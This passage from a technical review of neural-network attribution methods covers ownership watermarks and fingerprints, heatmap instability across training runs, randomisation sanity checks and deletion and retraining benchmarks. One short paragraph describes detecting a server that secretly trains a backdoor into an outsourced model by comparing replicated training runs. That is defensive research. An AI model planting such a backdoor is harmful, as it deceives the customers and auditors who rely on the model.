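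This test did include an independently trained ResNet-18. When Shao and colleagues looked for the mark in that network, about half the bits matched, as expected by chance. The closest match had a 0.012 probability of arising by chance, just above their limit of 0.01. But the real marks had probabilities of around one in ten trillion or less, so an owner could set a much stricter limit and still detect them.

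A planted mark doesn't make the attributions false. LIME measures how the output changes when patches are hidden, and the marked network does respond to the hidden patches in the pattern of the letters, because its owner trained it to. But this behaviour on a few secret images with parts missing doesn't show what the network relies on when it is given an ordinary photo of a dog.

Ownership tests may not need attributions. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, propose a simple test in which the owner picks images that the original model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. Suppose the original and the suspect are each 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of images. If they disagree on an image the original gets right, the suspect must be wrong, so this can happen on at most 10% of images. The remaining disagreements, at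 least 5% of all images, fall among the 10% that the original gets wrong, so the suspect answers differently on at least half of those. A few of the original's mistakes are usually enough to clear an innocent model.

This test did about as well as the best existing schemes on two benchmarks. Godinot and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks should be harder, and point out that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, offers no theoretical guarantee about false alarms. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes a related difficulty for fingerprints made from images close to the boundary between two classes. It remains unresolved how close the images should be for the test to recognise altered copies without flagging unrelated models.

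### Thirty networks that differ only by chance

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) tested how much retraining a network changes its attributions. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training images. All 30 reached accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

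For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues calculated every pixel's mean attribution across the networks, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. They then divided the overall size of the means by the overall size of the standard deviations:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares over all pixels. If the networks produce identical heatmaps, σ is zero and the ratio is infinite. Now suppose network A gives two pixels scores of 4 and 0, while network B gives them 0 and 4. Both pixels have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the ratio is 1, which doesn't look alarming even though the networks rely on entirely different pixels.

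A pixel's average squared score equals its squared mean plus its squared standard deviation, so the average heatmap's share of the total is SNR² / (1 + SNR²). This share is half in the two-pixel example, and the last column of the table gives its approximate value for ResNet18. SHAP, also in the table, estimates Shapley values.

| Method, on Imagenette | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Share common to the ResNet18 networks |
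|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 26% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 33% |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 32% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 30% |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 13% |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 58% |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | 85% |

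For the plain gradient, the variation between training runs is 70% larger than the part they share. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are only slightly better, although both address saturation. Implementation invariance doesn't help, because these networks have learned different functions despite similar accuracy.

The differences are sometimes large enough to change how a person would interpret the heatmap. For one photograph of a golf ball, the gradient maps of two networks highlighted almost entirely different areas. Woerl and colleagues chose such examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often this happens. A second measure, based on visual similarity, ranked the methods similarly, except that LIME did somewhat worse.

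Top-layer Grad-CAM is the most stable. A plausible reason is that in a ResNet, only averaging and one linear layer follow the last feature maps, so the gradient doesn't pass through any more nonlinear layers. VGG19 has several more layers after that point, and its ratio is lower. But the comparison also favours Grad-CAM because its final step normally removes negative scores, so scores from different networks can't cancel. Even meaningless maps, with a random number between 0 and 1 at every pixel, would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, which gives a ratio of 1.73. A ratio of 2.36 is therefore less impressive than the comparison with 0.59 suggests. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, since an edge detector ignores the network and would have an infinite ratio.

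Woerl and colleagues checked whether the variation came from their fast training schedule. A slower, more conventional schedule gave a ratio of 0.79 for the gradient, so the schedule wasn't the main cause. They also trained a set of networks from identical starting weights, leaving only the randomness of training. The ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but the networks still differed in which parts of the image they highlighted, so fixing the starting weights isn't enough to make a profile reproducible.

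### Depth, width and averaging

Woerl and colleagues studied the effect of network design using small networks that classify pictures of clothing. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, and trained 20 networks for each combination. Networks with more filters had more stable gradients. The ratio grew roughly with the square root of the number of filters, as one would expect if each extra filter adds a partly independent route from input to output and the random differences average out.

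Deeper networks had less stable gradients, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling (which keeps only the largest activation in each small area) markedly reduced stability. The simplest linear networks were the most stable. Training such a network has a single best solution, so different starting weights lead to nearly the same result. A deep nonlinear network has many good solutions, and which one training finds depends on chance. Woerl and colleagues note that their results could also be explained by nonlinear layers amplifying small numerical differences.

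The effect of depth is less regular in the larger networks. On Imagenette, ResNet101 has noisier gradients than ResNet18 but a more stable top-layer Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ResNet18 has the more stable Grad-CAM, with a value of 1.59 compared with 1.37 for ResNet101.

Averaging heatmaps over many networks removes most of the variation. The random part shrinks by the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 networks improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times, and averaging 50 improves it about 7 times. For the ResNet18 gradient, 30 networks would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2. This requires training all those networks, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

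Averaging makes the heatmaps reproducible again and shows what this training recipe tends to produce. Woerl and colleagues mainly have in mind scientists who use a classifier to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. The peculiarities of one network get in the way of that work, but someone auditing a particular model needs to see them. In the two-pixel example, the average heatmap gives both pixels a score of 2, which is right for the pair of networks but wrong for each of them. If a hospital has bought the one network out of 30 that relies on a hospital tag, averaging will make the tag almost invisible in the heatmap.

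Averaging also does not remove errors that all the networks share. If saturation makes the gradient zero in every network, the average is zero too.

### Is the variation noise?

Whether a pattern in an attribution counts as noise depends on the purpose. A pattern that appears in one training run but not the next can help to identify a network if it recurs across many images, but it makes conclusions about networks in general harder to draw, because it may disappear when a developer retrains the model. An identity fingerprint should survive pruning, even if the pruned network makes new mistakes, and should change when someone retrains the network. A behavioural fingerprint should change if pruning causes new mistakes, and should stay the same if the retrained network behaves as before. The heatmaps in *InFIP* survived pruning, as an identity fingerprint should. The results of Woerl and colleagues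 suggest that many gradient-based attributions would fail as behavioural fingerprints, because they would change after retraining even if the network's behaviour did not.

That conclusion assumes that equally accurate networks behave alike, but they may not. Suppose two features, a and b, always have the same value in the training data. One network can learn f = a, another f = b, and a third f = (a + b)/2. All three are equally accurate on data where a and b match, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), each correct for its network. The networks would give different outputs on any input where a and b differed. In that case, a behavioural fingerprint should detect the variation between runs.

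Woerl and colleagues accept this possibility. After looking through many heatmaps, they suspect that the variation comes partly from networks focusing on different features of the same class and partly from background noise. They stress that the attributions aren't necessarily wrong, but that a single network's heatmap must sometimes leave out features that matter in the data. Jones, Springer and colleagues provide some independent support in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. They developed a way to isolate the features that a network uses, and found that networks with different architectures have less in common than standard measures suggest. Networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs were more alike, so attribution profiles might carry over better between them. However, Jones, Springer and colleagues compared different architectures, while Woerl and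 colleagues compared training runs of the same architecture.

Hiding parts of the image could show how much of the variation is real. Take a photograph on which networks A and B have different heatmaps, and find a region P that scores highly only for A and a region Q of the same size that scores highly only for B. Then hide each region in turn and measure how far each network's logit falls. These are two possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

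| | A, P hidden | A, Q hidden | B, P hidden | B, Q hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The networks rely on different regions | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The heatmaps differ only through noise | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Repeating this over many photographs and pairs of networks would let us estimate how much of the disagreement corresponds to a difference in behaviour. Hiding a region also makes the photograph look unnatural, but both networks receive the same damaged image, so some of that effect should cancel out.

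A dataset in which two features predict the class equally well would give a firmer answer. A researcher could add a tag to every training photograph of a horse, so that the tag predicted the class as well as the horse did, and train 30 networks. Testing them on horses without tags, and on tags without horses, would show how much each network relied on the tag. If the attributions were faithful, the tag would score higher in networks that relied on it more. Woerl and colleagues ran neither experiment, so their ratios are best read as a measure of how far one can generalise from a single network, not as an error rate for the attribution methods.

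### Behaviour that shows through

Attributions still carry considerable information about what a network does, at least when the tasks differ as much as estimating depth and finding edges. Song and colleagues compared 17 networks trained for different visual tasks, including these two and classifying objects. They checked whether networks with similar attributions also did related tasks, judging relatedness by how well a network trained for one task could be adapted to another. The rank correlation between attribution similarity and task relatedness was 0.62 for gradient maps, 0.69 for DeepLIFT, 0.84 for *ModelGiF* and only 0.36 for Zest.

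Smaller differences are harder to establish. Song and colleagues also trained one classifier on a full dataset, a second on the same data from a new random start, and a third from scratch without 128 of the images. Measured on those 128 images, the third was further from the first than the second was, which suggests that the curves reflect the missing data. But the researchers describe only one network of each kind per dataset, and variation between training runs could produce a gap like this by itself. They made a fourth classifier by adjusting the first to forget the 128 images. It stayed much closer to the first than the second did, so in this test shared origin affected the distance more than the data that the network was supposed to have forgotten.

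*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) uses comparisons between training runs to detect backdoors. A customer who outsources training can have several servers do the same job and compute the Zest distances between the resulting models. These distances help to expose a server that has secretly trained its model on a backdoor as well as the requested task. The distances between clean models show how much variation to expect from chance, which a single profile can't show.

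Woerl and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work. *Explanation as a Watermark* shows on GPT-2 that an owner can plant a pattern in a transformer's attributions, but this does not show whether a transformer's natural attributions would survive retraining. A test on vision transformers would need to fix the layer and the other Grad-CAM settings in advance, because otherwise a difference between settings could be mistaken for a difference between training runs.

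## Do attributions depend on what the network has learned?

Retraining a network changes many of its attributions, even when its accuracy stays the same. A cruder comparison is between a trained network and one that has learned nothing. If an attribution method produces much the same heatmap for both, the heatmap can't be evidence of what the trained network learned, and neither can a profile averaged from thousands of such heatmaps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this comparison into two tests.

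### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the weight test, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the layer that produces the logits down to the one that receives the pixels. After each step, the tester recomputes the heatmap and compares it with the original. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and also tested small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Randomising a single layer and leaving the others intact gave similar results.

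In the label test, the tester shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of these labels right. The network can only do this by memorising the pictures, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing. If its heatmaps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't show how pictures relate to their labels.

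| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes |
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Not reported separately |

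For Integrated Gradients, the answer depends on how one compares the heatmaps. In one example, a bird's shape was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of Inception. The rank correlation with the original heatmap also stayed well above zero when they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

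Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM passes, but this result is less certain than the table suggests. They also measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. On that measure, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for Inception stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two guided methods, which fail.

Guided Grad-CAM's failure affects the human studies by Selvaraju and colleagues. If its pictures barely depend on the weights, the workers who preferred VGG-16's pictures to AlexNet's may have been responding to VGG-16's architecture rather than anything the network had learned.

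### Why the outline survives

With gradient × input, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Suppose an image has four black pixels and four white ones with a value of 1:

| Pixels | Trained network's scores | Random network's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four black | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Four white | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 1, −2, 2, −1 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0, so the random network's ranking of the pixels doesn't predict the trained network's. Ignoring the signs raises the correlation to 0.78, because in both networks the black pixels have scores of zero and the white pixels have nonzero scores. Both heatmaps outline the white shape, and a person would probably call them similar.

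With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also multiply by the input image. Adebayo and colleagues checked the explanation by multiplying an image by different sets of random numbers, without a network, and found that the image's structure dominated the product. The effect is strongest for images that are mostly black, such as handwritten digits.

Convolution can produce outlines even without the multiplier. Suppose a filter with arbitrary weights of 2 and −1 slides along a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. It outputs 1 where both pixels are 1, −3 where a 1 meets a 5, and 5 where both pixels are 5. A ReLU then sets only the −3 to zero. If the network adds up the remaining outputs, the gradient is 1 for pixels inside the flat parts of the row, but −1 for the pixel just before the jump and 2 for the pixel just after it. The gradient therefore marks the edge even though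 the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a network with one convolutional layer and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper ones.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from the multiplier (x − x′). They computed Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without it while randomising the network's weights layer by layer from the top. Removing the multiplier roughly halved the structural similarity to the original heatmap, and the heatmaps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. DeepLIFT without its multiplier also changed when the weights were randomised. These results come from only about ten images, but they agree with the arithmetic.

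Leaving out the multiplier has a drawback that the test doesn't measure, which is that the resulting attributions show sensitivity rather than contribution. An outline in an Integrated Gradients heatmap correctly shows contribution, but it is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise the outlined object. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing attributions with and without the multiplier to see how much of a heatmap comes from the input alone.

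The result was different for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews, then randomised its weights. The median similarity between the new and original Integrated Gradients scores was near zero, with or without the multiplier. An embedding has no visible outline to preserve, and a token's score is the sum of hundreds of positive and negative terms, whose signs change with the weights. Profiles of language models built from token scores may therefore be less prone to this error than profiles of image models.

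### Backward rules that lose information

The input multiplier can't explain why guided backpropagation fails, because that method modifies the gradient but doesn't multiply it by the input. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Weili Nie and others had already shown that the method's output hardly depends on the weights under certain conditions, and that the method seems to reconstruct part of the input image.

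Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf gave a more general explanation in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). Many modified backward rules lose information about the later layers as they pass relevance down to the input. This is easiest to see with a rule that passes on only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two-thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one-third to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left neuron, and one of "dog" starts with all of it on the right.

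| Layers passed | "Cat": left, right | "Dog": left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

After five layers, the two explanations are almost identical. Randomising the last layer would change only the starting numbers, which hardly affect the relevance that reaches the pixels. If a neuron could instead pass 2 units straight down and −1 to the other side, the scores after three layers would be 14 and −13 for "cat" and −13 and 14 for "dog", so the information about the class would survive.

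LRP's ε-rule keeps negative contributions, so it doesn't lose the class in this way. Rules that favour positive contributions give cleaner heatmaps but are more at risk. Deep Taylor decomposition, as usually applied to image networks, is one of them. This may partly explain why *InFIP*, an ownership test that relies on it, found that VGG-16's heatmaps barely changed after fine-tuning that altered its predictions.

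### Objections to the tests

Heatmaps for a trained network and a random one can look the same even when both are accurate. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good heatmap could highlight it both for a trained network and for a random network that responds to anything bright. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, may have the same problem.

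They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object each time, and its heatmaps for untrained networks looked clearly different, so it passes this version of the test. The plain gradient also passes.

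The experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it responds enough, because Yona and Greenfeld judged example heatmaps by eye and the networks differed in every layer. A rule that loses information about the later layers could still pass the test if the early layers had learned to suppress the baboon. Someone using such a rule on an ordinary photograph of a dog would be unable to tell a trained network's heatmap from an untrained one's. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test may be too weak to separate useful methods from poor ones.

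Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test ranks methods very differently from tests that blur the highest-scoring parts of an image and measure the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly on the weight test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the blurring tests. Several of them helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but anyone can check their arguments.

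One argument concerns noise. Structural similarity is a product of two factors. If two patches A and B have the same average, one factor is 1 and the other is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how much the patches vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.03, a covariance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.51, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.015. A method that ignored the network and output new random numbers each time would have a covariance of 0 on average, so it would get an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which makes it easier for them to pass the test.

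The other argument is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph of a fisherman, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on the lake. A faithful method should therefore give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay important. If one activation is 10 and another is 1, and both get random weights from the same bell curve centred on zero, the weaker one contributes more only about 6% of the time. In Grad-CAM, for example, randomising the final layer changes how the method mixes the feature maps but doesn't change the maps themselves.

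Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in ResNet-34, most of the signal bypassed that layer, so the new logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the old ones. The LRP heatmap hardly changed, which was correct because the output had hardly changed either.

Binder and colleagues accept that an attribution should change when the network changes, but they would use the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods by the amount of change. They suggest counting only the pixels to which the lower layers respond, and leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that both are hard to define for networks in general. Randomising from the bottom might also be more informative, because it destroys the strong activations that otherwise remain.

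The original results support fewer conclusions after these objections. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depend on the weights. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who found that Integrated Gradients passes the test when the comparison keeps the signs, and the correlations that Adebayo and colleagues published are consistent with this. A profile that averages absolute scores discards the signs, so the problem returns. The gradient also passes the test, but noise would pass it too. Guided backpropagation still fails on the ordinary photographs and digits where people normally use it, though it can pass on tasks built to separate what the network uses from what it ignores.

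### The dead salmon

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution is only one of several kinds of method that produce plausible findings from untrained networks. They compare this to a problem in neuroscience, which researchers demonstrated by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard statistical methods of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

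Their own experiments test probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. They trained probes on each layer of BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the untrained copies. Much of the information is already in the token embeddings, and a probe can still recover it after it has passed through random layers.

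Not every finding disappeared. Méloux and colleagues also tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contain.

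Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher should state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D is the chosen measure of error. The researcher also has to compare the result with an alternative, such as a network with random weights or shuffled labels, using

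p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does as well, 20 random networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05. Méloux and colleagues write that no dead salmon can survive a test against fully random networks. This is too strong, because a threshold of 0.05 still lets through up to 1 in 20 false findings.

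The choice of score matters more for attribution. Méloux and colleagues suggest scoring attributions by their correlation with the real effects of changing the inputs, measured separately in each network. But gradient × input perfectly predicts the effect of setting an input to zero in any linear model, trained or random, so every random model would tie with the trained one, p would be 1, and a perfectly faithful explanation would fail the test. Taking the ranking from the untrained network and testing it on the trained one makes more sense for this purpose.

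Comparison with random networks also can't show which of several explanations is right. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. "The network uses A", "the network uses B" and "the network uses both" all predict the output perfectly. Choosing the shortest explanation still leaves a tie between the first two. Setting each neuron separately breaks the tie. If the input is 1 and A is set to 0, the output stays at 1, which "the network uses A" can't explain. Setting B to 0 rules out "the network uses B" in the same way. Méloux and colleagues think such ambiguity is the root cause of most dead salmons, and ask researchers to report all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

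Méloux and colleagues argue that better methods would not necessarily avoid the need for statistics, because many proposed improvements, such as random baselines, are already statistical remedies. They exempt exploratory work that only looks for hypotheses. This seems sensible, because a heatmap that prompts someone to check for a hospital tag is useful even if it would fail the test.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) applies a stricter version of this approach to profiles of neurons, requiring nine checks for each combination of a model and a set of prompts. Two test whether arithmetic or sampling alone could have produced the profile, and researchers should not interpret a profile that fails either one. The other seven measure how much the result depends on factors such as the number and length of the prompts, and researchers report them as limits on what they can conclude.

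### Genes that an untrained network also finds

Image researchers judge heatmaps by whether they highlight the object. Biologists judge attributions by whether the top genes make biological sense, which sounds more demanding. Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, tested how demanding this standard is, using a network that combines convolution and attention to recognise 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes. The network classified 93.1% of test samples correctly.

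Gradient × input gave high scores to well-known markers of the tissues where tumours start, such as KLK3 for the prostate, ALB for the liver and TG for the thyroid. Grundy then compared the top genes with a public database of gene sets whose activity changes when researchers disturb cells, for example with a drug. The top genes from gradient × input matched 54 of these sets, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false matches below 5%. Random genes with similar activity levels matched 14.9 sets on average, and the plain gradient's top genes matched none.

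Attributions from untrained networks also matched more sets than the random genes did, and the matches were specific to each tumour type and fitted the right tissue. The same was true of a list of the most active genes in each type, which needs no network. The trained network's matches alone therefore don't show that it had learned real biology, though many studies would conclude that they do. The input multiplier probably explains much of the untrained networks' matches. In a liver tumour, the gene for albumin is extremely active, so gradient × input can give it a high score with almost any weights, just as it outlines a white digit on a black background.

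A direct test on the classifier separated the lists better. Grundy replaced the values of the ten top genes for each tumour type and measured how far the classification margin, the lead of the correct type's logit over its rivals, fell:

| Source of the ten genes | Drop in margin, logits |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Attributions of an untrained network | 19.9 |
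| Highest average activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient, trained network | Less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | Less than 1 |

The trained network's attributions identified genes that mattered more to the classifier than the untrained network's did, so they reflect something the network learned. But the untrained network's list achieved about 70% of the effect. About 9 logits is therefore a better estimate of what the trained attributions added than the full 29, which comes from comparing the trained list only with random genes.

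In the original tests, the plain gradient responded to random weights more reliably than any other method, but the genes it picked had almost no effect here. It measures sensitivity, so it can pick a gene whose activity barely varies, even if the prediction would change sharply when that activity did. A method can depend on what the network has learned and still be a poor choice for finding the genes behind a prediction.

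Other recent work in biology treats agreement with existing knowledge just as cautiously. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) compares the 100 top-scoring genetic variants with known disease locations, but does not treat a match as validation. The model learned from the same population that supplied the comparison statistics, so a match may reflect a good model rather than a good attribution method. A low match is also ambiguous, because catalogues of single variants can miss those that act only in combination. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found attributions useful for spotting shortcuts and following what a model learned during training, but its biological conclusions depended on the baselines and controls. One part of the study used artificial data because the full network of influences between genes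 is rarely known for real cells.

Grundy's marker lists also varied from run to run. The Jaccard index divides the number of genes two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two lists of ten with four genes in common score 4/16, or 0.25. The average was 0.23 between networks with different random starting weights and 0.20 between different configurations of the model. Two laboratories could therefore train the same classifier on the same tumours and publish mostly different markers, both with convincing matches in the database. The gene sets that Grundy recovered mainly reflected which tissue a tumour came from, and healthy liver also makes albumin, so those matches would provide little information about cancer.

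## Do the inputs that score highly matter to the output?

Grundy replaced the top-ranked genes and measured how far the classifier's margin fell. Image researchers run the same kind of test with pixels, usually removing a few at a time in order of score. If a heatmap is faithful, removing its highest-scoring pixels should lower the output quickly.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tracks the network's output as pixels are removed from the complete photograph, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred image and tracks the output as the pixels are restored in the same order. Suppose a heatmap ranks the four patches of a photograph in the order ear, nose, leash and grass, and the network gives the complete photograph a 0.9 probability of "dog".

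| Patch | Deletion: probability after removing it | Insertion: probability after restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nose | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Leash | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.775 |

The average is the area under the curve. A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area, so researchers often subtract the first from the second, which gives 0.55 here. Reversing the ranking gives a deletion average of 0.575, an insertion average of 0.425 and a difference of −0.15.

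The curves depend only on the order of the scores. A heatmap with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1. Sensitivity-n, a test by Ancona and colleagues, also depends on the size of the scores. It removes random groups of n pixels and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in the output.

Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, describe the drawbacks of three common replacements. The average colour barely changes pixels that were already close to it, random values add fine texture that photographs don't have, and blurring may leave much of the information in place. The choice of replacement can also hide a method's weakness. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero even if they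 matter to the output, and a deletion test that replaces pixels with black can't reveal this because it leaves those pixels unchanged.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A deletion curve may fall because the missing pixels contained evidence for "dog" or, as Sundararajan and colleagues feared, because the network has never seen an image with such damage. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on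 such images.

Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues did this for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images, and measure their accuracy on damaged test images.

Lower accuracy is better, because the heatmaps must then have highlighted information that the new networks could not replace. Hooker and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and used a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

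On three sets of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than removing pixels at random, at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. Averaging over noisy copies of each image with SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. If a pixel's gradient is 3 on one noisy copy and −3 on another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while both variants give it 9. Squaring the scores without any noisy copies brought the basic methods slightly above random, probably because squaring moves strongly negative scores to the top of the ranking.

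Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs and found Grad-CAM among the best methods. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM may have benefited from its smooth maps, and smoothing another method's maps raised that method's performance to the same level.

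Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this suspicion more widely. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also found that, with 90% of each bird photograph removed at random, retrained networks were 61.95% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered, but only 5.33% if they formed a single rectangle. Scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones.

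Speckle could explain why Integrated Gradients does no better than scattered random pixels, but not why it does worse. Gevaert and colleagues point out that the shape and position of the missing region can be informative. If a heatmap marks the bird, removing the marked pixels may leave a bird-shaped hole. A retrained network can learn to recognise that hole, so a faithful heatmap could score worse than a random one.

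Retraining also changes the network being tested. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a source tag, and a faithful heatmap ranks the tag first. A new network trained without the tags will learn to recognise the horses themselves. Its accuracy will hardly fall, so ROAR will score the heatmap poorly even though it correctly showed what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network and that redundant features can hide a good ranking. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is reasonable, but shortcuts are often redundant with the real object, so removing them may not lower accuracy. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their own comparison because they consider it a test of what is informative in the data rather than what a particular model uses.

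### Grids with a known answer

Another way to test a heatmap is to build a network in which part of the image cannot affect the output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele made 2 × 2 grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For a chosen class, the localisation score is the share of the grid's positive attribution that falls inside the photograph of that class. If that photograph gets 6 units and the others get 2, 1 and 1, the score is 0.6. Spreading the attribution evenly would give 0.25.

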